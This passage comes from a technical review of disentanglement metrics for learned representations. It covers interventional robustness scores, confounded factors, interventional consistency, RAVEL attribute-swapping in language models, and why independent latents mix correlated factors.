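How often shape and colour agree does not affect this calculation, because setting the shape always leaves the colours evenly split. The weights reproduce this even split from the confounded data. In a pile of 1,000 objects with the original 10% fault rate, about 450 are red cubes and 50 are blue cubes. Each red cube gets a weight of $0.5/(1000 \times 0.45) = 1/900$ and each blue cube a weight of $0.5/(1000 \times 0.05) = 1/100$. Each colour then has a total weight of 0.5, which gives the correct mean for cubes, 1.25.

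Without the weights, the cubes average 1.45 because nine in ten are red. A blue cube is then 0.45 from that average, and the score for shape falls to $1 - 0.45/0.75 = 0.4$. The next table shows how both versions of the score change with the agreement rate.

| Agreement of shape and colour | Shape, adjusted | Colour, adjusted | Shape, conditioning only | Colour, conditioning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
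| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The encoder is the same in every row, but conditioning lowers its score as the correlation grows, sometimes below zero. Adjustment gives the correct score for correlations up to 99%.

In the last row, every cube is red and every ball is blue. The algorithm only compares combinations that occur in the data, so for cubes it compares the mean of all cubes with the mean of the red cubes, which are the same objects. It finds no difference for either factor and returns 1 for both. But if someone made a blue cube, $Z$ would drop from 1.5 to 1. The estimate is wrong because positivity has failed. This failure is visible in the raw weights, since those of the cubes add up to only 0.5 and the other half belongs to blue cubes that do not exist. Rescaling the weights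 to add up to 1, which is needed to get the scores in the last row, hides the failure.

A small sample can have the same problem even when positivity holds. At a fault rate of 1%, a pile of 100 objects has a 37% chance of containing no blue cubes and no red balls, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. In that case the estimate for shape is 1 instead of 2/3. Even if the pile contains a few of these objects, the estimate depends heavily on them, because it gives each blue cube 99 times the weight of a red one.

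If every combination is present, IRS also detects an error that the consistency score of Shu and colleagues largely misses when the correlation is strong. A supposed colour latent that equals $S$ has an IRS of 0 for colour, however rare the faults are.

### When one factor causes another

The adjustment formula does not hold in Example B, where $V_1$ affects $V_2$, and this can distort the score. The factors there are also normally distributed, so they are unbounded and the worst-case disagreement of a blended latent would be infinite. To get a finite score, let $W_1$ be 1 if $V_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and define $W_2$ from $V_2$ in the same way. With the correlation of Example B, $W_1$ and $W_2$ agree exactly three quarters of the time.

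For the latent $Z = W_1 + 0.5\,W_2$, the adjustment gives the wrong score for $W_1$. Replacing $V_1$ with a random draw from its usual positive values makes $V_2$ positive with probability 3/4, so $Z$ averages 1.375. Setting $W_2$ to 0 then moves $Z$ to 1, a distance of 0.375. The case $W_1 = 0$ is symmetric, and the denominator is again 0.75, so the correct score for $W_1$ is $1 - 0.375/0.75 = 0.5$. Under the adjustment's assumption that $W_2$ stays evenly split when $W_1$ is set, the average is 1.25 and the score is 2/3. The adjustment gives the correct score of 1/3 for $W_2$, because setting $V_2$ does not affect $V_1$.

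If a hidden common cause had produced the same data, 2/3 would be the right answer for $W_1$, so the user has to know the causal graph.

The error doesn't affect a perfect latent. If $Z$ depends on $W_1$ alone, it cannot change while $W_1$ is fixed, so it scores 1 whatever the causal graph is. The adjustment can give a misleading score only for imperfect encoders, where the size of the score matters.

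### The experiment on dSprites

Suter and colleagues tested the score on dSprites, a dataset of 737,280 black-and-white images of simple figures that vary in shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. They trained a plain VAE and four variants whose objectives encourage independent latents, giving each model ten latents. They used the settings from the original publications without tuning them for robustness.

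"Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms" compares IRS with two other disentanglement scores. The feature-importance score trains random forests to predict each factor from the latents, and is high when each latent helps predict only one factor. The mutual-information score is high when each latent shares information with only one factor. The paper also reports informativeness, which is how accurately the random forests predict the factors from all the latents.

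| Model | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

β-TCVAE comes first on IRS and last on feature importance. Suter and colleagues attribute its low feature-importance score to two things. Its developers had not counted shape as a factor when they tuned it, and the trained model used only a few of its ten latents. The scores also differ in how they average over unused latents, so part of the disagreement comes from the averaging. For this reason, Suter and colleagues consider the scores of individual latents more informative than the totals.

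Across all 50 latents, IRS and the mutual-information score were positively correlated, but some latents did well on mutual information and badly on IRS. For example, the sixth latent of the DIP-VAE ranked in the top 18% on feature importance and the top 33% on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% on IRS. On average it followed the object's scale almost linearly, but with the scale fixed, changing the orientation or either position coordinate could still shift its value considerably. Another latent of the same model followed vertical position and did well on all three scores.

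Scores that compare a latent with one factor at a time can miss such effects when each is small but they add up. For example, suppose a latent equals 0 or 1 depending on the scale, plus 0.1 for each of three binary nuisance factors that is switched on. If all four factors are independent and evenly split, scale explains 97% of the latent's variance and each nuisance explains about 1%. In the worst case, however, the nuisances together move the latent by 0.15 from its average, out of a possible 0.65, so the IRS is 0.77.

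The experiment supports the claim that IRS detects weaknesses that the other scores miss. It did not test how IRS handles correlated factors, because dSprites contains every combination of factor values exactly once and so needs no adjustment.

### Rare events, inactive latents and copies

Taking the worst case makes the score sensitive to rare values. Suppose a latent encodes the shape correctly, except that a lens flare in one picture out of a hundred switches it to the value for the opposite shape. If the flare is one of the labelled factors and is unrelated to shape, the latent averages 0.99 for cubes, but setting the flare moves it to 0. The expected maximal disagreement is 0.99 and the denominator is only 0.5, so the score for shape is −0.98. The score for the flare is 0. The maximum in $D$ therefore matches the latent to the flare, although the latent encodes the correct shape in 99%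 of pictures. The example also shows that the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, even when the factors are independent.

Suter and colleagues see this sensitivity as a reason to use the score, because a rare failure can matter a great deal in a critical application. They recommend using IRS alongside the information-based scores. They also argue that outliers in the observations are generally harmless, because the score compares averages, and that a robust average can replace the ordinary one if necessary. This addresses the concern about noisy images but not the one about the flare, whose effect is systematic. It also doesn't help on a dataset like dSprites, where each subgroup is a single image and one badly encoded image can set the maximum.

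Inactive latents cause a different problem. A latent equal to $0.001\,S$ has an IRS of 1 for shape, because the normalisation removes its scale, and the score of a constant latent is 0 divided by 0. Such latents have little effect on the weighted average because their weights are close to zero. But this also means that the total score of an encoder that uses only a few latents depends almost entirely on those few. β-TCVAE had the highest IRS in the experiment but also the lowest informativeness.

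The score also does not require different latents to represent different factors. In Example A, an encoder whose two latents both equal $S$ gets a perfect score for each latent, although it has lost the colour. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) object in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* that existing metrics, including IRS, fail to match factors to distinct latents. They propose choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total mutual information.

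Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) tested copying in *Measuring Disentanglement* by constructing latents directly from the factors instead of training a network. IRS was 0.9 whether two or four latents copied each factor, while the mutual information gap and SAP, which depend on each factor having a single best latent, were both 0. Carbonneau and colleagues see little harm in such copies, since it usually matters more that each latent responds to only one factor than that each factor has only one latent. Suter and colleagues also allow several latents per factor. Accepting copies doesn't address the encoder that has lost the colour, so IRS needs a separate measure of informativeness.

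### Labels, bins and unmeasured factors

IRS requires labels for the factors, but the learner is often supposed to discover those factors itself. Suter and colleagues note that in robotics the factors are often known and can be controlled in experiments, and that nobody had yet found a way to quantify disentanglement without knowing them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a large comparison, finds that all the disentanglement metrics it covers need either many labels or access to the full generative process.

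The labels also have to be complete. In one test, Carbonneau and colleagues built a perfect representation of eight factors and gave the metrics labels for only some of them. Most metrics kept their scores, but IRS did not. IRS relies on the latents being fixed whenever all the labelled factors are, which is false if an unlabelled factor also varies. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that metrics with this weakness should not be used on real data, where some factors nearly always go unmeasured.

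Researchers still use IRS on such data. Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* to measure the robustness of models of simulated and real speech. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, they aimed to separate phoneme from speaker identity. Their method's representations were more robust than those of the VAE-based models. They were also more robust than those of large self-supervised audio models, but less informative. Real recordings also vary in pitch, pace and background noise, so a low IRS here could mean that the latents mix phoneme and speaker or that they encode one of these other properties.

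Binning lowers the score further. Carbonneau and colleagues found that IRS is unlikely to reach 1 even for a perfect representation, because observations in the same bin can have slightly different factor values. Suppose a latent equals a factor spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we divide the factor into ten bins. Values can differ from their bin's average by up to 0.05 and the denominator is 0.5, so the score cannot go much above 0.9. Narrower bins raise this ceiling but need more data. IRS did better in other respects. It fell steadily as they added noise to a perfect representation, and 1,000 observations were enough for a fair estimate in their test with randomly mixed latents.

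### Agreement with other metrics

Later comparisons confirm that IRS often ranks encoders differently from other metrics. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* covers six training methods, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds per dataset. Most of the metrics were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, and mildly correlated on other datasets, but IRS was only partly correlated with the rest. In theory, the metrics based on interventions should agree when the factors are independent, so the paper suggests that IRS may differ because of how it is computed. Good training settings generally transferred better from one dataset to another when they were chosen by IRS than by other metrics.

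Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three datasets and measured how well other metrics predicted IRS. Most had weak or even negative rank correlations with it, whether or not the factors were independent. The exception was a metric of their own called minimality, which was strongly correlated with IRS throughout. For a deterministic latent $Z_j$ with discrete values and a factor $G_i$, minimality is

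$$m_{ij} = \frac{I(Z_j; G_i)}{H(Z_j)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, the total amount of information in the latent. It is the share of the latent's information that concerns the factor.

Despite this correlation, minimality and IRS respond differently to confounding. In Example A, the latent $Z = S + 0.5\,C$ has a minimality for shape of 0.5 when shape and colour are independent, 0.68 when they agree 90% of the time and 1 when they always agree. Almudévar and Ortega intend this rise, because more of the information in the latent is about shape when the factors are correlated. But repainting a cube has the same effect on the latent in all three cases. Minimality is also the same for colour as for shape, because $Z$ determines both factors completely, whereas IRS is 1/3 for colour and 2/3 for shape, because changing the shape moves $Z$ twice as far as changing the colour.

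Mahon and colleagues tested which metrics predict success on unfamiliar combinations of factors. They removed all images with a particular shape and size from the training data, trained an encoder on the rest, and tested whether a classifier could recognise the missing combination from the latents. Across three datasets, the correlation between IRS and the classifier's accuracy was 0.106, the lowest of the ten metrics they compared. Their own best metric, the accuracy with which a single matched latent predicts its factor, reached 0.850. But on two of the datasets nearly all the encoders performed at chance level, so there was little variation in accuracy for any metric to predict. On 3dshapes, where some encoders did better, the correlation for IRS was 0.668, much higher than the overall figure but still lower than for most of the other metrics.

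### Use in a definition of interpretable representations

The quantities behind IRS also have a theoretical use. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) study how a machine can explain its decisions through concepts a person understands. They define human-interpretable representation learning as learning a representation that lets a machine and a particular person communicate. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different concepts to understand the same diagnosis.

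Marconato and colleagues use a more general form of PIDA in part of their theory. Suter and colleagues compare a latent's mean before and after setting the nuisance factors, whereas the general form compares its whole distribution, using any divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are). This detects changes that don't affect the mean. For example, if a latent is always 0.5 for blue objects but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for red ones, its mean is the same for both colours but its distribution differs.

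They call a representation disentangled with respect to the factors if

$$\max_j \min_i \ \text{EMPIDA}(G_i, Z_j) = 0.$$

In other words, every latent has a factor such that, once that factor is fixed, changing the others does not affect the latent. This condition needs no normalisation, because a disagreement of zero is zero in any units. They define content-style separation by applying the same condition to a group of latents and a group of factors, so that the latents for the relevant content must not respond to irrelevant style. They also use the framework to explain concept leakage, where a latent named after one concept carries information about another, as a failure of disentanglement.

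This condition does not guarantee interpretability, because a constant latent satisfies it, and so can a latent that scrambles its factor's values in a way no person could follow. Marconato and colleagues therefore require alignment, a stronger property that relates the machine's latents to the concepts of the person receiving the explanation. They develop it first for concepts that can be changed independently, then for concepts that are independent only in blocks, and finally for concepts that influence one another arbitrarily.

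## Tests that intervene on the latents

IRS measures how an encoder responds when a factor in the world changes. Other tests, such as the restrictiveness test of Shu and colleagues, change one latent and observe the model's output. The first kind of test examines the encoder and the second examines the generator, so a model can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose the printer in Example A never loads the wrong cartridge, so that every cube is red and every ball is blue. Two models learn from photographs of these objects:

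| | Latents from the encoder | Picture from the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $(S, C)$ | shape $z_1$, colour $z_1$ |
| Model 2 | $(S, S)$ | shape $z_1$, colour $z_2$ |

Both models reconstruct every training picture perfectly. To test them on the factors, we paint a cube blue. Model 1 passes because it encodes the cube correctly as $(1, 0)$, but Model 2 fails because it encodes it as $(1, 1)$, exactly like a red cube. To test them on the latents, we take the latents of a red cube, $(1, 1)$, and set the second one to 0. Model 2 passes this time because it draws a blue cube. Model 1 still draws a red one, because its decoder takes the colour from the first latent.

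A robot needs only a good encoder to recognise objects, but editing pictures through the latents also requires a good decoder. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) warn that a latent can be correlated with a factor and still have no effect on it when the model generates a new picture, a problem that scores based only on the encoder do not detect.

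### Counterfactuals inside an image generator

*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) treats a trained image generator as a structural causal model. The generator turns random latents into a picture through a sequence of layers, and each layer's computation acts as an equation in the causal model. An intervention overwrites some of the generator's internal values and reruns the later layers. The result is a counterfactual, the picture that the same latents would have produced if those values had been different.

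They define disentanglement through transformations of pictures, such as darkening the hair. A transformation $T$ is extrinsically disentangled if changing a single latent has the same effect:

$$T(g(z)) = g(T'(z)),$$

where $g$ is the generator and $T'$ changes only one coordinate of $z$. But these generators draw their latents independently, so this definition cannot cover correlated properties such as skin colour and hair colour. Besserve and colleagues therefore add a second definition. A transformation is intrinsically disentangled if changing only one group of internal variables, such as some of the channels in a hidden layer, has the same effect. Internal variables can be correlated because they may depend on the same latents.

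An intervention is faithful if it always produces pictures that the original generator could have produced. Besserve and colleagues prove that an intervention is faithful exactly when its effect on the pictures is intrinsically disentangled. They call a group of variables modular if each of its possible values can occur with each possible value of the other variables in the layer. Any change to a modular group that stays within the group's own range is disentangled. Modularity thus allows the group to be correlated with the other variables but, like positivity, requires every combination of their values to be possible. For example, a generator that could draw only red cubes and blue balls would have no separate modules for shape and colour.

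To find modules without labels, they generated two pictures, copied one channel's values from the second into the first, and recorded which pixels changed on average. They then grouped channels that affected similar areas. In a VAE trained on celebrity photographs, the channels formed three groups, which controlled the background, the face and the hair. Repeated groupings agreed on over 90% of the channels, but agreement dropped considerably with four groups. Swapping the face group between two pictures changed the facial features but kept the hair.

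The method also worked on BigGAN, a larger generator trained on many kinds of objects. One hybrid of a koala and a teddy bear showed a teddy bear in a tree. Image classifiers labeled some of these hybrids differently, which suggests that some classifiers rely on the background and others on the object. But Besserve and colleagues mostly judged by eye whether a swap had changed only one property.

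### Unconfoundedness and counterfactual generativeness

*On Causally Disentangled Representations* replaces this visual judgement with a score and adds a second score for overlap between latents. It objects that a barely trained model with poor reconstructions can get a good IRS, and that IRS allows one latent to represent two strongly correlated factors.

The unconfoundedness score (UC) penalises such sharing. It first uses IRS to match each factor $G_i$ with a set $Z_I$ of latents, whose size $\rho$ the user chooses. It then averages the overlap over all $S$ pairs of factors:

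$$\text{UC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{I \neq J}\frac{|Z_I \cap Z_J|}{|Z_I \cup Z_J|}\right].$$

For example, suppose latents 1 and 3 represent only one of three factors, while latent 4 represents both of the others. One of the three pairs of factors overlaps completely, so UC is 2/3.

The counterfactual generativeness score (CG) tests the decoder. Changing the latents for the background should change the background in the picture, and changing all the other latents should not. The score compares these two average causal effects (ACE):

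$$\text{CG} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\,\big|\text{ACE}_{Z_I} - \text{ACE}_{Z_{\setminus I}}\big|\,\right],$$

where $Z_{\setminus I}$ contains the latents outside $Z_I$. A separately trained classifier measures the effects. It gives the probability that the decoded picture shows the factor's original value, first with the original latents and then with the chosen latents moved as far as possible from where they were. The effect is the difference between the two probabilities. Ideally it is 1 for $Z_I$ and 0 for the rest, which gives a CG of 1. Because of the absolute value, however, a decoder in which the shape and colour latents had exchanged roles would also score 1.

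The paper introduces CANDLE to test models on confounded data. The dataset has 12,546 computer-generated images of objects in realistic scenes, which vary in six factors. Very large objects never appear indoors, so scene and size are correlated. The scene's natural light also interacts with an artificial lamp, a confounder that the dataset does not record. The next table gives some of the scores with five latents per factor.

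| Model | IRS | UC | CG |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| FactorVAE | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| FactorVAE with labels for 10% of the images | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| The same, with extra weight on reconstructing the object | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

FactorVAE had the highest IRS but scored low on both new measures. The models tended to reconstruct the background but lose the small object in front of it, and much of the CG score came from the scene alone.

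These results do not isolate the effect of confounding. On dSprites, which has no confounding, no model had a CG above 0.19. UC was much higher there. Several models with one latent per factor scored 0.90, which means one of the ten pairs of factors shared a latent. But the two sets of UC scores are not comparable, because avoiding all overlap on CANDLE would take 30 latents, five for each of the six factors.

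### Interventional consistency

CG requires a classifier to inspect the edited picture, but the model's own encoder can replace it. We change one latent, decode the result and encode the output. If the latent keeps its new value and all the others keep their old ones, the model is interventionally consistent. Lanzillotta's master's thesis, *Study of the Interventional Consistency of Autoencoders* (2021), is about this property, and Leeb and colleagues based several measurements on it.

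Let $h(z) = E(D(z))$ be the result of decoding and re-encoding, and let $z'$ be $z$ with latent $j$ replaced by a new random draw. The response of latent $k$ is given by

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_k(z') - h_k(z)\big|^2.$$

If the latents are independent standard normals and the model is perfectly consistent, each diagonal entry $M_{jj}$ is 1 and the other entries are 0. An inactive latent has an $M_{jj}$ of 0. If two latents strongly affect each other, they may together represent one factor, such as an angle.

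This test needs no labels, but it cannot show whether the encoder or the decoder is wrong. Models 1 and 2 above both turn $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(z_1, z_1)$, one because of its decoder and the other because of its encoder.

A perfect result also doesn't show that the latents are the factors. In the original Example A, with its 10% fault rate, an encoder could use its first latent to record whether the wrong cartridge was loaded and its second to record the colour. Together these determine the shape, so the decoder can reproduce it. Every edit gives a possible object, and re-encoding that object returns exactly the edited latents. But changing only the second latent changes both colour and shape, turning a red cube into a blue ball.

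With labels, Leeb and colleagues can detect such blends. They draw the new value of latent $j$ from encodings of pictures that differ only in factor $c$, and call the resulting response $M^*_{cj}$. Their causal disentanglement score is the share of the total response that belongs to each latent's main factor:

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{\sum_j \max_c M^*_{cj}}{\sum_{c,j} M^*_{cj}},$$

which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. They trained β-VAEs with 24 latents on Shapes3D. Raising the penalty weight β from 1 to 8 increased this score from 0.52 to 0.78 and IRS from 0.48 to 0.64.

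In one model, latents 4 and 20 were both correlated with the object's scale. Editing latent 20 also changed latent 4, but editing latent 4 did not change latent 20. Leeb and colleagues concluded that latent 20 controlled the scale and that latent 4 was correlated with it only because latent 20 affected both. A score based on prediction had given latent 4 credit for the scale.

Plain consistency is the wrong goal when one factor causes another, as in Example B. *FlexCausal* lets an edit change the latents downstream, so it trains with a modified version of this test. After decoding and re-encoding, the edited latent must keep its new value, and its descendants in the causal graph must take the values given by the model's equations.

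### Swapping one attribute in a language model

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long vector of activations. It has no separate encoder and decoder for factors. Researchers look for a feature in this vector, which may be a few of its coordinates, or a direction or subspace that isn't aligned with them. They can then overwrite the feature and let the model finish its computation.

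Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test in *RAVEL* whether such an edit changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For the 3,552 cities, the attributes are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test a feature for the continent, they run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and copy the feature's value into the model's run on a prompt about Paris. The answer should change to Asia if the prompt asks for the continent of Paris, but should still be French if it asks what language people there speak.

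Let $\text{II}(F, x, x')$ be the model's answer to prompt $x$ after feature $F$ has received the value it takes for prompt $x'$. Let $A_E$ be the correct value of attribute $A$ for the original entity, and $A_{E'}$ its value for the other entity. The two scores are

$$\text{Cause} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{II}(F, x, x') = A_{E'}\big], \qquad \text{Iso} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathbb{E}\big[\text{II}(F, x^*, x') = A^*_E\big],$$

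where each expectation is the share of prompts for which the equation holds, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes and $x^*$ is a prompt about another attribute $A^*$. The disentanglement score is the average of Cause and Iso.

Huang and colleagues compared eight methods for finding the feature in Llama2-7B, an older model. The next table gives each method's scores, in per cent, on held-out entities and on held-out prompts.

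| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Directions of high variance that help predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Latents that help predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | A subspace from which a linear classifier can read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary masking | Neurons chosen by the effect of swapping them | 52.2 | 49.8 |
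| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A subspace chosen by the effect of swapping it | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking | As for masking, but also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | As for DAS, but also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite a vector as a longer list of latents, of which only a few are active at a time. The methods that trained directly on the effects of swaps did best. The sparse autoencoder scored no better than an edit that does nothing, which would score about 50 (a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 100) as long as the model answers all the prompts correctly.

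In a further comparison, all five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues note that a perfect score may be impossible if the model itself entangles two attributes.

The scoring also has the same problem as Example B. It treats the attributes as if none affected another, although a city's country determines its continent. If a language model inferred the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan would also change its continent to Asia, and the country feature would get a lower isolation score.

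### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have raised the scores on RAVEL. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses an additional network to choose where and how to intervene, and outperforms MDAS on Llama3-8B with about 2.4 times the training compute. But high scores can mislead. One version of HyperDAS scored about 94% when it could blend information from many tokens with adjustable weights, but people couldn't interpret the pattern of weights. The same version failed completely when each token had to exchange information with only one other.

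Results for sparse autoencoders are mixed. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) finds that DAS is best at locating causal variables and that sparse autoencoder latents are no better than individual neurons. *SAEBench* (2025) applies RAVEL by training a mask that selects which latents to copy from one city to another. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a training penalty meant to reduce feature splitting, where several latents share one concept. The penalty reduced splitting but left the RAVEL score about the same.

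In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly compare what latents respond to with what changes when they are edited. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how strongly these concepts were correlated. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most sparse autoencoder latents were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several latents. Even so, editing the latent most strongly correlated with a concept often changed several concepts. The effects of editing two different latents hardly interfered with each other, so latents can act separately without each controlling a single concept.

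More flexible ways of defining features may improve the scores further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from nonlinear methods on MIB's task of locating causal variables. But Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently expressive map can align any network with any algorithm. A successful edit through such a map is therefore weak evidence of how the network normally works.

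### Edits that never occur naturally

Huang and colleagues take the new value of a feature from a real prompt because most possible values never occur for any input. The edited vector may still be one that never occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, copying coordinates between natural vectors must eventually produce unnatural ones. For example, if the natural vectors form a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ are both natural, but copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives $(0.9, 0.9)$, which is outside the disc. The disc lacks the modularity that Besserve and colleagues require, because some combinations of coordinates are missing.

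An intervention that moves latents outside their natural range may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It can also activate computations that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, while still giving the expected answer. To study this problem, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an edit showed whether the edit's success had depended on them.

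On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", DAS readily found the hidden pathways planted in the model. When these pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, they accounted for most of the model's preference in 81–100% of DAS's successful edits. Two common measures of how far an edited vector is from natural ones were worse than chance on this task at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway.

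Liu and Chen did better with a test on the later layers. They reran the model while keeping each neuron in those layers within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The test worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

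In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one restricted form of DAS on subject–verb agreement. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary use of these methods, but the low figures exclude edits that relied on unusual combinations of normal values.

Even a natural edit tests only the attributes that the questions cover. A country feature could also change a city's currency without losing points on RAVEL, which has no questions about currency. RAVEL takes the feature's new value from a real prompt, but replacing Paris with Tokyo changes the country, language, continent and location all at once. A feature that combined several of these could pass if the later layers used only its information about the country. Testing whether the feature depends only on the country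 would require changing the country in the input, keeping everything else about the city the same, and measuring the feature.

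## Correlated factors without interventional data

Most datasets contain no interventions. Researchers traditionally looked for statistically independent latents in such data, but this approach fails when the factors are correlated.

### Why independent latents mix correlated factors

Suppose an encoder recovers two factors in separate latents, each up to an invertible function, so that $Z_1 = h_1(G_1)$ and $Z_2 = h_2(G_2)$. If these latents were independent, then $G_1 = h_1^{-1}(Z_1)$ and $G_2 = h_2^{-1}(Z_2)$ would be independent too. So when the factors are correlated, no encoder can recover them this way and also make the latents independent.

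For example, let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be standard normal factors with a correlation of 0.9. Their mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 0.83$ nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), and rescaling each factor separately cannot change it. But the latents

$$Z_1 = \frac{G_1 + G_2}{\sqrt{3.8}}, \qquad Z_2 = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{\sqrt{0.2}}$$

are independent standard normals with a mutual information of zero. They match the usual target distribution of a VAE exactly, and an objective that penalises dependence gives them the best possible score. Yet raising $G_1$ by one unit while $G_2$ stays fixed moves $Z_1$ by 0.51 and $Z_2$ by 2.24. It is possible to keep one latent clean, by setting $Z_1 = G_1$ and $Z_2 = (G_2 - 0.9\,G_1)/\sqrt{0.19}$, but the other then still mixes the factors.

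Träuble and colleagues proved a version of this for likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data. Their Proposition 1 concerns models of the form

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x \mid z) \prod_i p(z_i)\, dz,$$

where the distribution of the latents is fixed in advance and makes them independent. It assumes that the true factors are dependent and that some smooth map with a smooth inverse turns their distribution into that of the latents. The model can then match the true distribution of the data if and only if its latents are entangled. Here "disentangled" means that the Jacobian of the map from factors to latents, its matrix of partial derivatives, is diagonal after reordering.

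The proof translates the model's latents back into factors. If the latents are independent and unmixed, the model implicitly treats the factors as independent, so it gives too much probability to rare combinations and too little to common ones. When each observation determines its factors, the resulting loss in average log-likelihood, which entangled models can avoid, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the one the model implies. In the Gaussian example, the smallest possible loss for a disentangled model is 0.83 nats per observation, which is the mutual information of the factors.

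The problem is less severe when the factors are independent, because disentangled and entangled models can then tie for the best likelihood. If the factors are correlated, letting the model learn a correlated distribution for its latents makes a tie possible again, but does not favour the disentangled solution. Simon and colleagues give an extreme example in which the decoder copies its latents unchanged. With a sufficiently flexible distribution over the latents, this model can fit any data without finding any factors.

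### Träuble and colleagues' experiments

Training an autoencoder involves more than maximising likelihood, so the proposition left open whether the methods of the time would separate correlated factors anyway. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to find out. They trained 2,880 without supervision, using six VAE variants with six settings and five random seeds each, and the other 1,380 on pairs of images.

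The images came from Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, a dataset of a robot arm. In each experiment, they correlated one pair of factors by sampling training images with probability

$$p(g_1, g_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(g_1 - \alpha g_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ adjusts for the different ranges of the two factors. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. They sampled all the other factors uniformly.

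To measure entanglement, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latents and recorded how important each latent was for each prediction. They linked a latent to a factor if its importance for predicting that factor exceeded a threshold. The pairwise entanglement score of two factors is the highest threshold at which shared latents still connect them. The table gives the average score of the correlated pair.

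| Correlated pair | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.4$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On Shapes3D, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.38, while the median for the other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. The increase was much smaller on the other two datasets, where even uncorrelated factors were harder to separate.

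When size and angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, one latent typically followed the two increasing together, and another followed deviations from that trend. This is the same sum-and-difference solution as in the Gaussian example. Standard disentanglement scores averaged over all factors did not reveal the problem, because the remaining factors were still well separated.

The models could handle unfamiliar objects despite entanglement. One Shapes3D model accurately reconstructed combinations of size and angle that had essentially no chance of appearing in training. The encodings of these combinations extended the pattern formed by familiar ones, so the two factors formed a regular grid in the latent space, but the grid lines were not aligned with the latent axes.

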